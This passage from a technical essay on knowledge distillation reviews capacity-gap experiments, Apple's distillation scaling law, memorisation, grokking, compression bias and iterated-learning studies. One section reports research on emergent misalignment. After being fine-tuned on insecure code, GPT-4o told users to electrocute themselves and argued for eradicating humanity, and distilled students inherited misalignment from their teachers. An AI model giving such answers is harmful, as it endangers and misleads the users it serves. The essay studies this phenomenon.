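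The other assumptions also limit where the result applies. Dang and colleagues argue that a student with fewer layers or a smaller hidden dimension is roughly a subspace of its teacher. This is reasonable for a linear model, but in a deep network the changes that adjusting the weights can produce depend on their current values, so there is no fixed subspace to project onto.

### What small students do with difficult examples

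The same paper tests language models on mathematical reasoning. Two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, wrote answers to mathematics problems. For each problem, one version of the transfer set included the answer to which the student, before training, assigned the highest probability, and the other included the answer with the lowest. The unlikely answers contain more that is new to the student, but they are harder to learn.

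After one pass through the data, students of every size did better with the likely answers on nearly all of ten benchmarks. After five passes, the result depended on the student:

| Student's parameters | Benchmarks where likely answers were better | Benchmarks where unlikely answers were better | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 billion | 6 | 3 | 1 |
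| 7 billion | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 billion | 1 | 9 | 0 |

On the MATH benchmark, the smallest student scored 57.6% after training on likely answers and 44.4% after training on unlikely ones. The largest scored 92.0% and 93.0%.

Dang and colleagues also measured how well Gemma, one of the two teachers, could predict the students' answers. The 7-billion-parameter student's answers became easier for Gemma to predict after training on either transfer set. The 1.5-billion-parameter student's answers became harder to predict after it trained on likely answers, and stayed about as hard to predict after it trained on unlikely ones. In one example, after training on unlikely answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter student repeated the question and then gave the same wrong answer over and over. The 3-billion-parameter student kept repeating an intermediate step, and the 7-billion-parameter student finished the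 solution correctly.

The small students in that example had learned to imitate the look of a worked solution but could not complete one. This is a cruder failure than learning $3.8a$, and it may have a different cause. Dang and colleagues do not identify a feasible subspace in their experiments, and they allow that the small students may have been unable to optimise for the difficult answers as well as unable to represent them.

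The students differed in earlier training as well as size, because the five models came from several lines of the Qwen family, including one specialised in mathematics. Each score is also the best of 20 checkpoints, selected on the benchmark itself, which inflates every result and makes small differences hard to interpret. The large gaps for the two smallest students are more convincing than the narrow reversals for the largest.

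### Apple's distillation scaling law

A small language model's overall shortfall is fairly predictable, even though nobody can list everything the model leaves out. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of text. The students learned from scratch, using only the teacher's soft labels.

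For ordinary training without a teacher, they use an existing kind of formula for a model's cross-entropy on new text:

$$L(N, D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the error that no model can remove. The loss falls towards $E$ as both $N$ and $D$ grow. For a distilled student, the formula becomes

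$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}} \left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1} \left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $L_S$ | The student's cross-entropy on new text, where lower is better |
| $L_T$ | The teacher's cross-entropy on new text |
| $N_S$ and $D_S$ | The student's parameters and training tokens |
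| $\tilde{L}_S$ | The loss that the same student would have reached with ordinary training on the same number of tokens |
| Last bracket | The shortfall due to the student's limited size and data, which shrinks as either grows |
| $1/L_T^{c_0}$ | A factor that enlarges the shortfall as the teacher improves |
| Middle bracket | A switch between two rates of growth in the shortfall, centred where $L_T/\tilde{L}_S = d_1$ |

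The remaining symbols are positive constants estimated from the experiments. The constant $f_1$ sets how gradual the switch is, and $c_1$ sets how much the rate changes. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

The capacity gap arises because a better teacher has two opposing effects on the student's loss. Lowering $L_T$ lowers the first term but raises both factors that multiply the student's shortfall. Suppose, for illustration, that a better teacher lowers $L_T$ from 2.40 to 2.30 while the student's shortfall grows from 0.10 to 0.25. The student's loss then rises from 2.50 to 2.55 despite the better teacher. A larger student or more training data reduces the shortfall, so the student can benefit from a better teacher before the gap appears.

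The researchers distilled ten teachers into students of five sizes. As the teachers improved, the students improved at first but eventually got worse. The KL divergence between student and teacher rose with the teacher's ability in every case, which suggests that better teachers were harder to imitate.

Every factor in the second part of the formula is positive, so the formula always predicts that the student will be worse than its teacher. But some students in the experiments did slightly better than weak teachers, so the formula is only an approximation for those pairs.

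Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for longer and a large teacher trained for less time should therefore produce equally good students if their losses are equal. For this reason, the researchers describe the gap between teacher and student as one in learning capacity, not in size alone.

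In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proposed a "law of capacity gap", under which the best teacher's size grows in proportion to the student's. Busbridge and colleagues treat this as a special case of a more general rule, in which the best teacher's loss falls as a power of the student's size. Zhang's law holds when every teacher gets the amount of training that makes the best use of its computing budget, because a teacher's size then determines its loss.

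The law also predicts when distillation is worth using. With a modest number of training tokens, a student can do better with a good teacher than with ordinary training. Given enough tokens, ordinary training matches distillation and usually surpasses it, because it can reach the best solution for a model of that size, while distillation can do so only with the ideal teacher.

All of these results concern average loss. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the error of 0.36 measures how far the student falls short of the teacher, but it doesn't show that the student has learned a proxy. The scaling law has the same limitation.

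### A dispute about how much the gap matters

The students in Apple's experiments started with no knowledge. But developers who distil reasoning usually start with a capable pretrained model and fine-tune it on solutions written by a teacher, a method called chain-of-thought distillation. Two papers from 2025, *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* and *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reported a capacity gap with this method too. A developer would therefore have to try several weaker teachers before choosing one.

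*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) points out that these papers compared students only after distillation. It repeats the first paper's experiments on five mathematics benchmarks, with students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and adds each student's score before distillation. In most cases distillation had made the student worse, so the comparison between teachers had mostly measured which one harmed the student less.

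The cause of the damage is uncertain, but too much training may be part of it. Students that received fewer updates lost less on one benchmark, and a remedy proposed in the earlier work appeared to succeed largely because it made fewer updates.

Kajitsuka and colleagues object to two other choices in the earlier experiments. Those experiments kept only problems that both teachers had solved, which removed the extra correct solutions a stronger teacher can provide. They also included students larger than their teachers, which developers trying to save computing power would rarely use. Both choices are reasonable for isolating the gap, but they make its practical importance harder to judge.

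For their own test, the researchers chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 percentage points on average. They compared a teacher with 14 billion parameters to one with 72 billion, and a teacher that wrote short solutions to one that wrote long solutions, both with 32 billion parameters.

They counted a task as showing the gap if the weaker teacher produced better students at the smallest sizes and this advantage shrank or reversed as the students grew. (In the second comparison, the short-solution teacher counted as the weaker one.)

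| Teachers compared | Tasks where distillation helped | Tasks of these that showed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 14 and 72 billion parameters | 11 | 8 |
| Short and long solutions | 10 | 2 |

The paper concludes that the gap does not consistently dominate. This is clearly true of the second comparison, but in the first the pattern appeared in most of the tasks where distillation worked. Tasks where the teachers differed greatly in ability, such as sorting words or closing brackets in the right order, support the conclusion more strongly. In those tasks, the better teacher produced students that were at least as good at every size.

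The better teacher's advantage came mainly from solving more problems, 1.3 to 1.8 times as many on those two tasks, which gave its students more solutions to learn from. When the researchers gave both teachers' students the same problems, most of the advantage disappeared. So the capacity gap may still exist for each example, but a stronger teacher can outweigh it by supplying more correct examples.

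These counts are not very reliable. Each task had about 100 test problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and most results came from a single training run. Kajitsuka and colleagues argue that noise is more likely to hide a gap than to create one. But even if a weaker and a stronger model taught equally well, the weaker one would come out ahead by chance at the smallest student size about half the time. When the researchers repeated four representative tasks with three random seeds, no gap held up across seeds.

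The researchers advise developers to first confirm that distillation improves the student at all. If it does, and one teacher is much better than the others at the task, they recommend using that teacher.

### A larger teacher that made a small student worse

On-policy distillation can cause the gap in another way, because the teacher has to score text that a weak student wrote. In *SOD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied students that solve problems by writing and running Python code over several steps. With the usual method, a 0.6-billion-parameter student had noticeably lower average accuracy when its teacher had 14 billion parameters than when its teacher had 4 billion.

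The researchers trace this to mistakes in using the tool. If the student runs faulty code, the tool returns a wrong result, and everything the student writes afterwards builds on it. In ordinary text a student usually drifts from its teacher gradually, but here it can do so in a single step. The teacher's predictions then become more uncertain and less useful, but the training loss still gives them the same weight. A small student makes more of these mistakes early in training, and the researchers argue that a larger teacher widens the mismatch.

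Their method, step-wise on-policy distillation (SOD), gives less weight to the teacher at steps where the two models disagree strongly. For step $k$, it measures the average gap $d_k$ between the log-probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the tokens the student wrote. The paper defines the weight as a product of ratios between neighbouring steps, which simplifies to

$$w_k = \min\left(\frac{d_1 + \epsilon}{d_k + \epsilon},\; 1.2\right) \quad \text{for } k \geq 2,$$

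where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first step has a weight of 1. If the disagreement at a later step is four times as large as at the first, the teacher's signal there counts for a quarter as much. If the student recovers, the weight rises again.

With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, SOD raised the smallest student's average accuracy across four benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming from 20.0% to 24.2%, and a 1.7-billion-parameter student's from 36.3% to 43.0%. Under SOD, both students also did better with the 14-billion-parameter teacher than with the smaller one, so the reversal disappeared.

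Ignoring the teacher completely after the first mistake worked much worse, with the larger student averaging 31.9%. Partly correct attempts evidently still contain steps where the teacher can help.

These results cover one model family and one kind of tool. Both methods also reward correct final answers, so the results don't isolate the effect of distillation. SOD with every weight set to 1 has the same objective as the usual method, yet with the larger student the paper reports 34.7% for that version and 36.3% for the usual method. Differences of one or two points therefore mean little, although SOD's gains are larger than that.

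### Is the teacher's size the cause?

Changing the weights on the 14-billion-parameter teacher's scores made it the better teacher, so it was not simply too large for a 0.6-billion-parameter student to learn from. The student could use some of what the larger teacher offered, but the usual training method hindered it. By contrast, no training method would let the student that could only use $a$ output $3a + b$.

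Another set of measurements counts against a simple effect of size. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher pushes a student towards correct answers, without training the student. At points where the student's text could continue in several ways, they generated many continuations to estimate how often each next token led to a correct answer. From these estimates, they worked out which change to the student's logits would most improve its chance of answering correctly. They compared this with the change that distillation would make, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

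The table gives average scores with 95% confidence intervals on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the last row, the teacher is the student model itself, given one of its own correct solutions.

| Teacher | 0.6B student, BoolQ | 0.6B student, MMLU | 1.7B student, BoolQ | 1.7B student, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.018 ± 0.024 | 0.000 ± 0.026 | 0.040 ± 0.024 | 0.017 ± 0.041 |
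| 8 billion parameters | 0.018 ± 0.022 | 0.011 ± 0.032 | 0.053 ± 0.028 | 0.014 ± 0.037 |
| 14 billion parameters | 0.016 ± 0.021 | 0.015 ± 0.032 | 0.036 ± 0.035 | 0.017 ± 0.035 |
| The student with a correct solution | 0.047 ± 0.021 | 0.040 ± 0.028 | 0.028 ± 0.024 | 0.010 ± 0.024 |

For the smaller student, the three external teachers' scores were too close to tell apart. The student's own correct solutions scored higher on average than any of the three, whereas the larger student's best score on BoolQ came from the 8-billion-parameter teacher. Armandpour and colleagues conclude that the best teacher depends on the student's capacity, and suggest that a small student benefits from reasoning in a style it can follow. However, many of the intervals overlap, and a score for the direction of one update does not show how a student would perform after thousands.

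The study also raises the question of whether SOD should reduce the teacher's influence where the two models disagree. The teacher's guidance was slightly better aligned with success where they disagreed more, and it was better aligned on the student's failed attempts than on its successful ones. The tasks may explain the difference from SOD, since BoolQ and MMLU involve no faulty code whose results can mislead both models. The link between disagreement and useful guidance was also very weak, with correlations below 0.05, so disagreement alone is a poor guide to which of the teacher's corrections to trust.

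Size is best treated as a rough stand-in for several differences between a teacher and a student. In Apple's experiments, the teacher's loss predicted the result, and knowing its size as well did not improve the prediction. The comparison of same-origin and cross-origin teachers suggested that the teacher's origin can also matter. To show that a student is too small, an experiment would have to vary the training method, the data and the starting weights, and find that the student still could not match its teacher. The 0.6-billion-parameter student has not been shown to be too small, because it learned more from the same 14-billion-parameter teacher when trained with SOD.

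## Does limited capacity force a model to learn general rules?

One reason to expect a small student to learn general rules is that a rule takes less space than a list of cases. We can check how far this argument holds by counting bits.

Suppose a teacher gives a yes-or-no answer to each of 1,000 inputs. A student could store the answers in a table at one bit each, which costs 1,000 bits. Now suppose that a rule 50 bits long gets 980 of the answers right. The student could instead store the rule and a list of its 20 exceptions. Picking out one of 1,000 inputs takes about 10 bits, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$, and the right answer for an exception is just the opposite of the rule's. The total is

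$$50 + 20 \times 10 = 250 \text{ bits.}$$

A student with room for only 150 bits can't store the table or the full list of exceptions. It does best by keeping the rule and ten exceptions:

| What the student stores | Bits | Expected correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 answers from the table, guessing the rest | 150 | 575 |
| The rule alone | 50 | 980 |
| The rule and ten exceptions | 150 | 990 |

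The rule also gives an answer for inputs outside the 1,000, which the table doesn't cover. In this sense, limited capacity can push a student to generalise, but only if the rule has few exceptions. With more than 95, the table would need less capacity than the rule and its list of exceptions. If the teacher's answers were random, there would be no rule to find.

A learner that looks for the shortest description won't necessarily choose the rule the developer intended. Suppose another rule takes 45 bits and has the same 20 exceptions among these inputs, but gives different answers elsewhere. Its total description length is 245 bits, so the learner will choose it. This rule is a proxy, like the extra $0.8a$ in the previous section, and testing on the original 1,000 inputs would not expose it.

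A 150-bit limit doesn't determine which of these two rules is learned either, because each fits within it along with ten exceptions. Limited capacity only excludes descriptions that are too long. To choose between two that fit, the learner must also prefer shorter descriptions, and it may not measure length the way a person writing out the rule would.

### How much a language model can store

Neural networks have a measurable storage limit. To find it, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random token sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers then measured how many bits a trained model saved when used to compress the sequences. As they added training sequences, the total saving grew and then levelled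 off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

A model with 6.86 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences. Doubling parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

The researchers then trained models on web text, which does contain patterns. The models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With larger datasets, they memorised less about each passage and got better at predicting new text. Near the point where the data matched the model's capacity, predictions on new text got worse before they improved, an effect known as double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest, as "one theory", that predictions improve because a model with no room to store passages separately has to share information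 between them.

The turning point moved with the model's capacity, which supports this theory. But the researchers exceeded each model's capacity by adding data, and a model also learns more about language from more text. To isolate the effect of capacity, an experiment would have to vary the model's size while keeping the data fixed.

The measurements also suggest that many distilled students have more than enough capacity to memorise their training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a student with 0.6 billion parameters could store about 2.2 billion bits. A training set of 25,000 solutions, each 500 tokens long, would take about 215 million bits to store uncompressed with a vocabulary of 150,000. This comparison is rough, because the 3.6-bit estimate comes from models with at most 20 million parameters and a pretrained student has already used some of its capacity.

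Storage can be much scarcer relative to the data when a student is trained from scratch. At the same rate, the smallest model in Apple's distillation experiments would have about one bit of storage per thousand tokens of the largest dataset. Limited storage could therefore plausibly shape a student that learns language from its teacher, but it is a less likely explanation for what a student learns from a modest set of worked solutions.

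### Small models can learn the rule before they run out of room

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, kept the data fixed and varied the model. They trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo a prime $p$, with half of all possible pairs for training and half for testing. With $p = 113$, the training set has 6,328 pairs, and memorising the answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits. In their own test, which used single answers instead of long sequences, Song and Ye measured that these models stored about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorising the training set would need roughly 55,000 parameters.

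The smallest models failed on both the training and the test pairs. For several primes, the smallest models that succeeded on both had slightly fewer parameters than memorisation would need, so they must have learned a solution more compact than a lookup table, as the description-length argument predicts.

But somewhat larger models also generalised immediately, even though they had enough capacity to memorise every answer. Only models larger than these memorised the training pairs first and learned to divide later, a delay known as grokking.

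Song and Ye explain this by speed. They measured how long each model took to memorise random answers with the same information content as the real ones. If $f$ is the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill, the number of passes through the data was roughly

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.11 f}.$$

A dataset that fills half of a model's capacity takes about 3,100 passes to memorise, while one that fills a tenth takes about 37. A smaller model therefore memorises the same data more slowly, and it may learn the rule first. The model size at which memorising became as fast as generalising correlated with the size at which consistent grokking began, although the two differed systematically. On this account, limited capacity helps a model generalise even when it has well over the capacity needed to memorise the data.

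A large model that has already memorised its data can still switch to the general rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes this to the relative parameter norms of two circuits, parts of the network that each compute an answer differently. A circuit's parameter norm measures how large its weights are. The researchers compared networks that contained only a memorising circuit with networks that contained only a generalising one. As the dataset grew, the memorising circuit needed a larger norm to produce equally confident answers, while the generalising circuit needed the same norm for any amount of data.

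A table of memorised answers grows with every answer added, while a general rule stays the same size, so with enough data the rule needs smaller weights than the table. Developers often train with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights and so favours the circuit that can work with smaller ones. This happens in large networks as well as small ones, so weight decay can push a model towards a compact solution even when it has plenty of spare capacity.

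The switch isn't always complete. At least 6 of 200 runs in that study ended with middling accuracy on the test data, as might happen when neither circuit is much more efficient than the other. Modular arithmetic is also an unusually favourable case because one exact rule covers every example, whereas ordinary language has few such rules.

### Distilled students memorise less than other models of their size

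*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compares how much two models of the same size memorise from the same training text. If only capacity mattered, the amounts should be about equal. In the main experiment, which used the Pythia family of open models, the researchers fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on one million passages of web text, then trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models on the same passages. The baseline learned to predict the actual next token, and the student learned to match the teacher's soft labels at temperature 2.

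The researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 50 exactly. They repeated the test with two other model families:

| Share of passages memorised | Pythia | OLMo-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | 8.90% | 3.45% |
| Baseline | 0.17% | 0.40% | 0.86% |
| Student | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.26% |

The teachers memorised more than the baselines, as expected from their larger size, though the two groups also differed in the number of training passes. But the baseline and the student have the same size and architecture, so capacity alone can't explain why the student memorised so much less. The difference must come from what each learned to predict. The student still memorised less than the baseline when the researchers also counted approximate repetitions.

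The Pythia student also predicted new text slightly better than the baseline, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 17.31 against 17.69. Distillation therefore reduced memorisation without making the student worse at predicting text. This doesn't show that the student learned more general rules, because a model can reproduce fewer passages without having learned any new rule.

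Borkar and colleagues explain the difference using 696 passages that the teacher and the baseline had memorised but the student had not. On these passages, the baseline assigned high probability to the correct tokens even though its predictions were fairly uncertain overall. The researchers call this "forced memorization", because a hard label rewards only the correct token. With soft labels, a student can learn a flatter distribution when it can't match the teacher's certainty.

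This explanation is probably incomplete, because the teacher was confident about those 696 passages, so its soft labels for them should already have been close to hard ones. However, the temperature of 2 flattens those labels, and a higher temperature reduced memorisation even more, as expected if the explanation is right.

A student trained only on teacher-generated text also memorised 0.07% of the original passages, although it learned from hard labels. A simpler possible explanation for its low rate is that the teacher generated everything after the first 50 tokens of each passage, so the student saw the original continuation only where the teacher reproduced it.

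The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the baseline had not. The soft-label student reproduced only 18 of them (0.9%), and the student trained on the teacher's text reproduced 50. Both counts include only exact repetitions, so the students may have learned parts of other passages. Borkar and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on machine translation by Dankers and Raunak, who found that students usually inherit what their teachers have memorised.

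The passages the student did memorise fit the description-length argument better, because most of them took little space to store. Both the teacher and the baseline had also memorised 676 of the student's 706 memorised passages. These shared passages were easy to compress with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, and compressibility was the strongest predictor of which passages the student would memorise.

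But something that takes little capacity for one model to store may take much more for another. When Borkar and colleagues trained the three families on the same data, all of them tended to memorise compressible passages, but the passages they memorised were entirely different. Passages that were easy for one model to predict were hard for the others. The three families process text differently, which evidently affects how much capacity they need to store a passage. The same could be true of rules, in which case nobody could tell which of two rules would take up less of a model's capacity just by writing them both down.

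### Who loses when a model drops rare cases

In the example with 150 bits, the student gets 99% of the answers right, but its errors could be concentrated in one group. If all 20 exceptions concern the same group of 40 people, the ten that the student drops give that group an error rate of 25%. If some exceptions come up more often than others, training to reduce the average error will favour keeping the common ones over the rare ones.

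In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues looked for this effect in image classifiers. They compressed trained networks by pruning, which removes some of the weights, and by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the compressed networks did worse on rare kinds of image, and pruned networks were also more sensitive to corrupted images. The images on which pruned and unpruned networks most often disagreed were also harder for people to classify. The damage from heavy pruning was much less even than the damage from quantization.

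*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) measured how compression affects different groups of people, using a yes-or-no classifier and test images divided by sex and age. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. Relative to the original network, the error rate rose by 8% for the least affected subgroup and by 49% for the most affected. One subgroup's false positive rate roughly doubled. The study found that compression worsened the treatment of underrepresented groups at every level tested.

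Later work narrowed this conclusion. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that networks could lose up to 90% of their weights without becoming more biased if developers chose the pruning method carefully and then trained the network further, but bias emerged when they removed more. The damage therefore depends on how developers compress a model as well as how much. *Integrating Fairness and Model Pruning Through Bi-level Optimization* (2023) reviews several other studies in which pruning introduced bias or worsened existing disparities.

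This work on pruning does not show that distilled students lose accuracy on the same cases, because pruning removes parts of a trained network, while distillation trains another network on the teacher's outputs. Distillation may even reduce bias in pruned models, as it did in a study cited by *FairGRAPE* (2022). A student's accuracy is worth reporting separately for small groups and rare kinds of input, because a good average can hide a large loss in either.

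Forgetting rare cases can also be useful, such as when a rare passage in the training data contains someone's private details. But compression doesn't distinguish between those details and an unusual medical case that the student ought to remember.

### When fine-tuning teaches more than anyone intended

A model can also learn a rule that is too general. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity.

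Fine-tuning a model on insecure code is relevant here, even though it doesn't compress the model into a smaller one, because the training data fit more than one rule. The model could learn to write insecure code when someone asks for code, or it could learn to be harmful in general. The general rule has one fewer condition, so it takes fewer words to state. It may also be easier for the model to learn if earlier training has already taught it what harmful answers look like.

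Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found the general solution much easier to reach, on measures of efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the training data with small changes to the weights, and a stable one still fits if the weights are disturbed slightly. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result the same way. This result is the closest counterpart in language models to the 45-bit rule, since the solution that is easier to reach is the unwanted one.

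Zhang and colleagues then tried to teach a model the narrow task without the general harm. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate changed during training, hoping that some runs would reach a different solution. No run was meaningfully better aligned than another unless it also fit the training data less well. The apparent differences shrank as the researchers tested each model on more questions, which suggests that the differences were mostly noise. This is weak evidence that a narrow solution is hard to find, because the researchers varied only the learning-rate schedule and all the runs may have reached the same solution.

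### Why "be harmful" is too simple a description

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to test questions that were closer to the training questions. This suggests that the models had not learned one general rule to be harmful, since they should then apply it everywhere. The researchers measured closeness by comparing the models' internal activations for the test and training questions before fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, at whichever layer of the network gave the strongest result. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

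The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. When the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They also looked for a single direction in the models' activations that represented misalignment. The directions from models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model family), but the medical and insecure-code directions were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

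Askin and colleagues found a similar structure by training models on one kind of harmful answer at a time. Each kind paired one of three subjects (medicine, finance or sport) with one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). A model trained to tutor badly in one subject usually tutored badly in the others, but misalignment spread less readily from one task to another. In a separate experiment with an artificial language, misalignment spread more widely from tasks the model had already learned well.

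These findings suggest that the models learned something broader than the training task but narrower than "be harmful". How far the learned behaviour spread depended on which questions and tasks the model already treated as similar. This can fit a description-length account if a rule's description length depends on what the model has already learned, but then predicting which rule the model will learn requires detailed knowledge of that model.

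The evidence on size also counts against limited capacity as the cause. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. Only two became misaligned in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Across these models and GPT-4o, larger models tended to be more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67. If limited capacity were the cause, smaller models should have been more susceptible. The threshold at 200 billion is less certain, because Li, Dai and colleagues and Askin and colleagues both found misalignment in much smaller models, often after training on harmful advice.

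Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appeared late. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task at the last checkpoint before misalignment became statistically detectable. If the general rule were the easiest way to learn the task, misalignment should have appeared while the models were learning the task. But a small effect could have gone undetected at earlier checkpoints, and Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose steadily as models fitted their training data more closely.

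In many of these experiments, the update itself limits capacity. Most used LoRA, and Domingues and colleagues note that misalignment has appeared even with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest update LoRA allows. Such an update can encode few conditions and exceptions, whatever the size of the model. That could favour general changes, though it wouldn't explain why larger models are more susceptible to updates of the same rank.

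The effect is also sensitive to details that have little to do with harm. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this depended largely on a difference in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the same models. Domingues and colleagues add that the competing explanations rest on different models, datasets and training methods, so nobody has yet tested them against one another.

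In distillation too, a transfer set can fit both the rule a developer wants and a broader one, and the broader one may be easier for the student to learn. This can happen even when the student is no smaller than its teacher. Askin and colleagues also distilled misaligned teachers into students that started from the same aligned model and had the same capacity. Although the students trained on harmless prompts, they became misaligned, most strongly on the tasks their teachers had learned to do badly.

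## What happens when behaviour passes down a chain of people or ideal learners?

In one round of distillation, the student's own tendencies can change the behaviour it inherits only once. If that student teaches another, which teaches a third, similar tendencies act at every step, and changes too small to notice in one student can build up. Researchers studied such chains long before anyone distilled a language model, because human languages also pass from learner to learner.

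*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) uses the term iterated learning for the process in which an individual acquires a behaviour by observing someone who acquired it in the same way. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett used chains of people in experiments as early as 1932. In the late 1990s, several researchers began simulating chains of artificial learners to find out why languages are compositional, or built from reusable parts. For example, an English speaker who has never met the phrase "cyan pentagon" can picture one by combining the meanings of the two words. One explanation was that natural selection had favoured people whose brains were suited to compositional languages. The researchers left biological evolution out of the simulations to see whether repeated learning could produce such languages by itself.

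### The transmission bottleneck

A simulated learner sees meanings paired with signals, usually strings of letters. It works out a language from these pairs and produces its own signals, which become the next learner's training data. The first learner's data are random. Each learner sees signals for only some of the meanings, a limit called the transmission bottleneck.

A holistic language, in which the signals are unrelated to each other, can't pass through the bottleneck intact, because a learner can't guess a signal it has never seen. In a compositional language, a learner can work out the missing signals from their parts. The random early languages contain a few accidental regularities. When one learner extends a regularity to new meanings, the next learner sees clearer evidence for it. Kirby reports that compositional languages emerged with very different learners, from neural networks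 to programs that wrote explicit grammars. Up to a limit, these languages emerged faster when each learner saw less data.

Limited memory can also create a bottleneck. Kirby describes an experiment in which he and Monica Tamariz asked a chain of people to reproduce an abstract drawing, each working from the previous person's version. When the drawing stayed in view, the copies changed but remained as complex as the original. When the experimenters took it away as soon as people started to draw, the copies became steadily simpler, as measured by how much ordinary compression programs could shrink the scanned images. A distilled student can face both kinds of bottleneck, through too little data or too little capacity.

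### An invented language for moving shapes

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested whether languages change in the same way when people learn them. They asked university students to learn an "alien" language for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a black, blue or red circle, square or triangle that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. The first labels were random strings of two to four syllables.

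Each participant saw the labels for 14 of the 27 pictures, six times each, and then typed a label for all 27. Those answers became the language for the next participant, who saw a new random selection of 14. The experiment had four chains of ten people. The participants didn't know that they were learning from one another, and many didn't notice that the test included new pictures. They were trying to copy the language and had no reason to improve it.

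To measure copying errors, the researchers compared each label with the previous participant's label for the same picture. They counted the fewest letter insertions, deletions or replacements that would turn one into the other, and adjusted for length so that 0 meant identical and 1 completely different. For example, "tupim" and "tupin" differ in one letter out of five, which gives 0.2. To measure structure, they calculated how strongly the differences between labels correlated with the differences between pictures. They then shuffled the labels at random 1,000 times and counted how many standard deviations the real correlation lay above the shuffled ones.

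The average error fell by 0.75 and the structure score rose by 5.6 between the start and the end of the chains. Some of the later participants reproduced their predecessor's language perfectly, including the 13 labels they had never seen. They could do this only because most of the words had disappeared. The four chains began with 27 distinct words and ended with 2, 4, 5 and 4.

In one chain, "tuge" came to mean anything that moved horizontally and "poi" anything that spiralled, while bouncing objects had one word for each shape. All four chains eventually lost the distinctions between colours.

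The size of the bottleneck helps to explain why specific words died out:

| Number of pictures a word covers | Chance that a participant sees none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 9 | 0.015% |

A word for a single picture has only about one chance in 700 of appearing in all ten participants' training data, while a word that covers nine pictures is almost certain to. The nine pictures also need something in common, such as horizontal movement, or participants couldn't tell which unseen pictures the word applies to.

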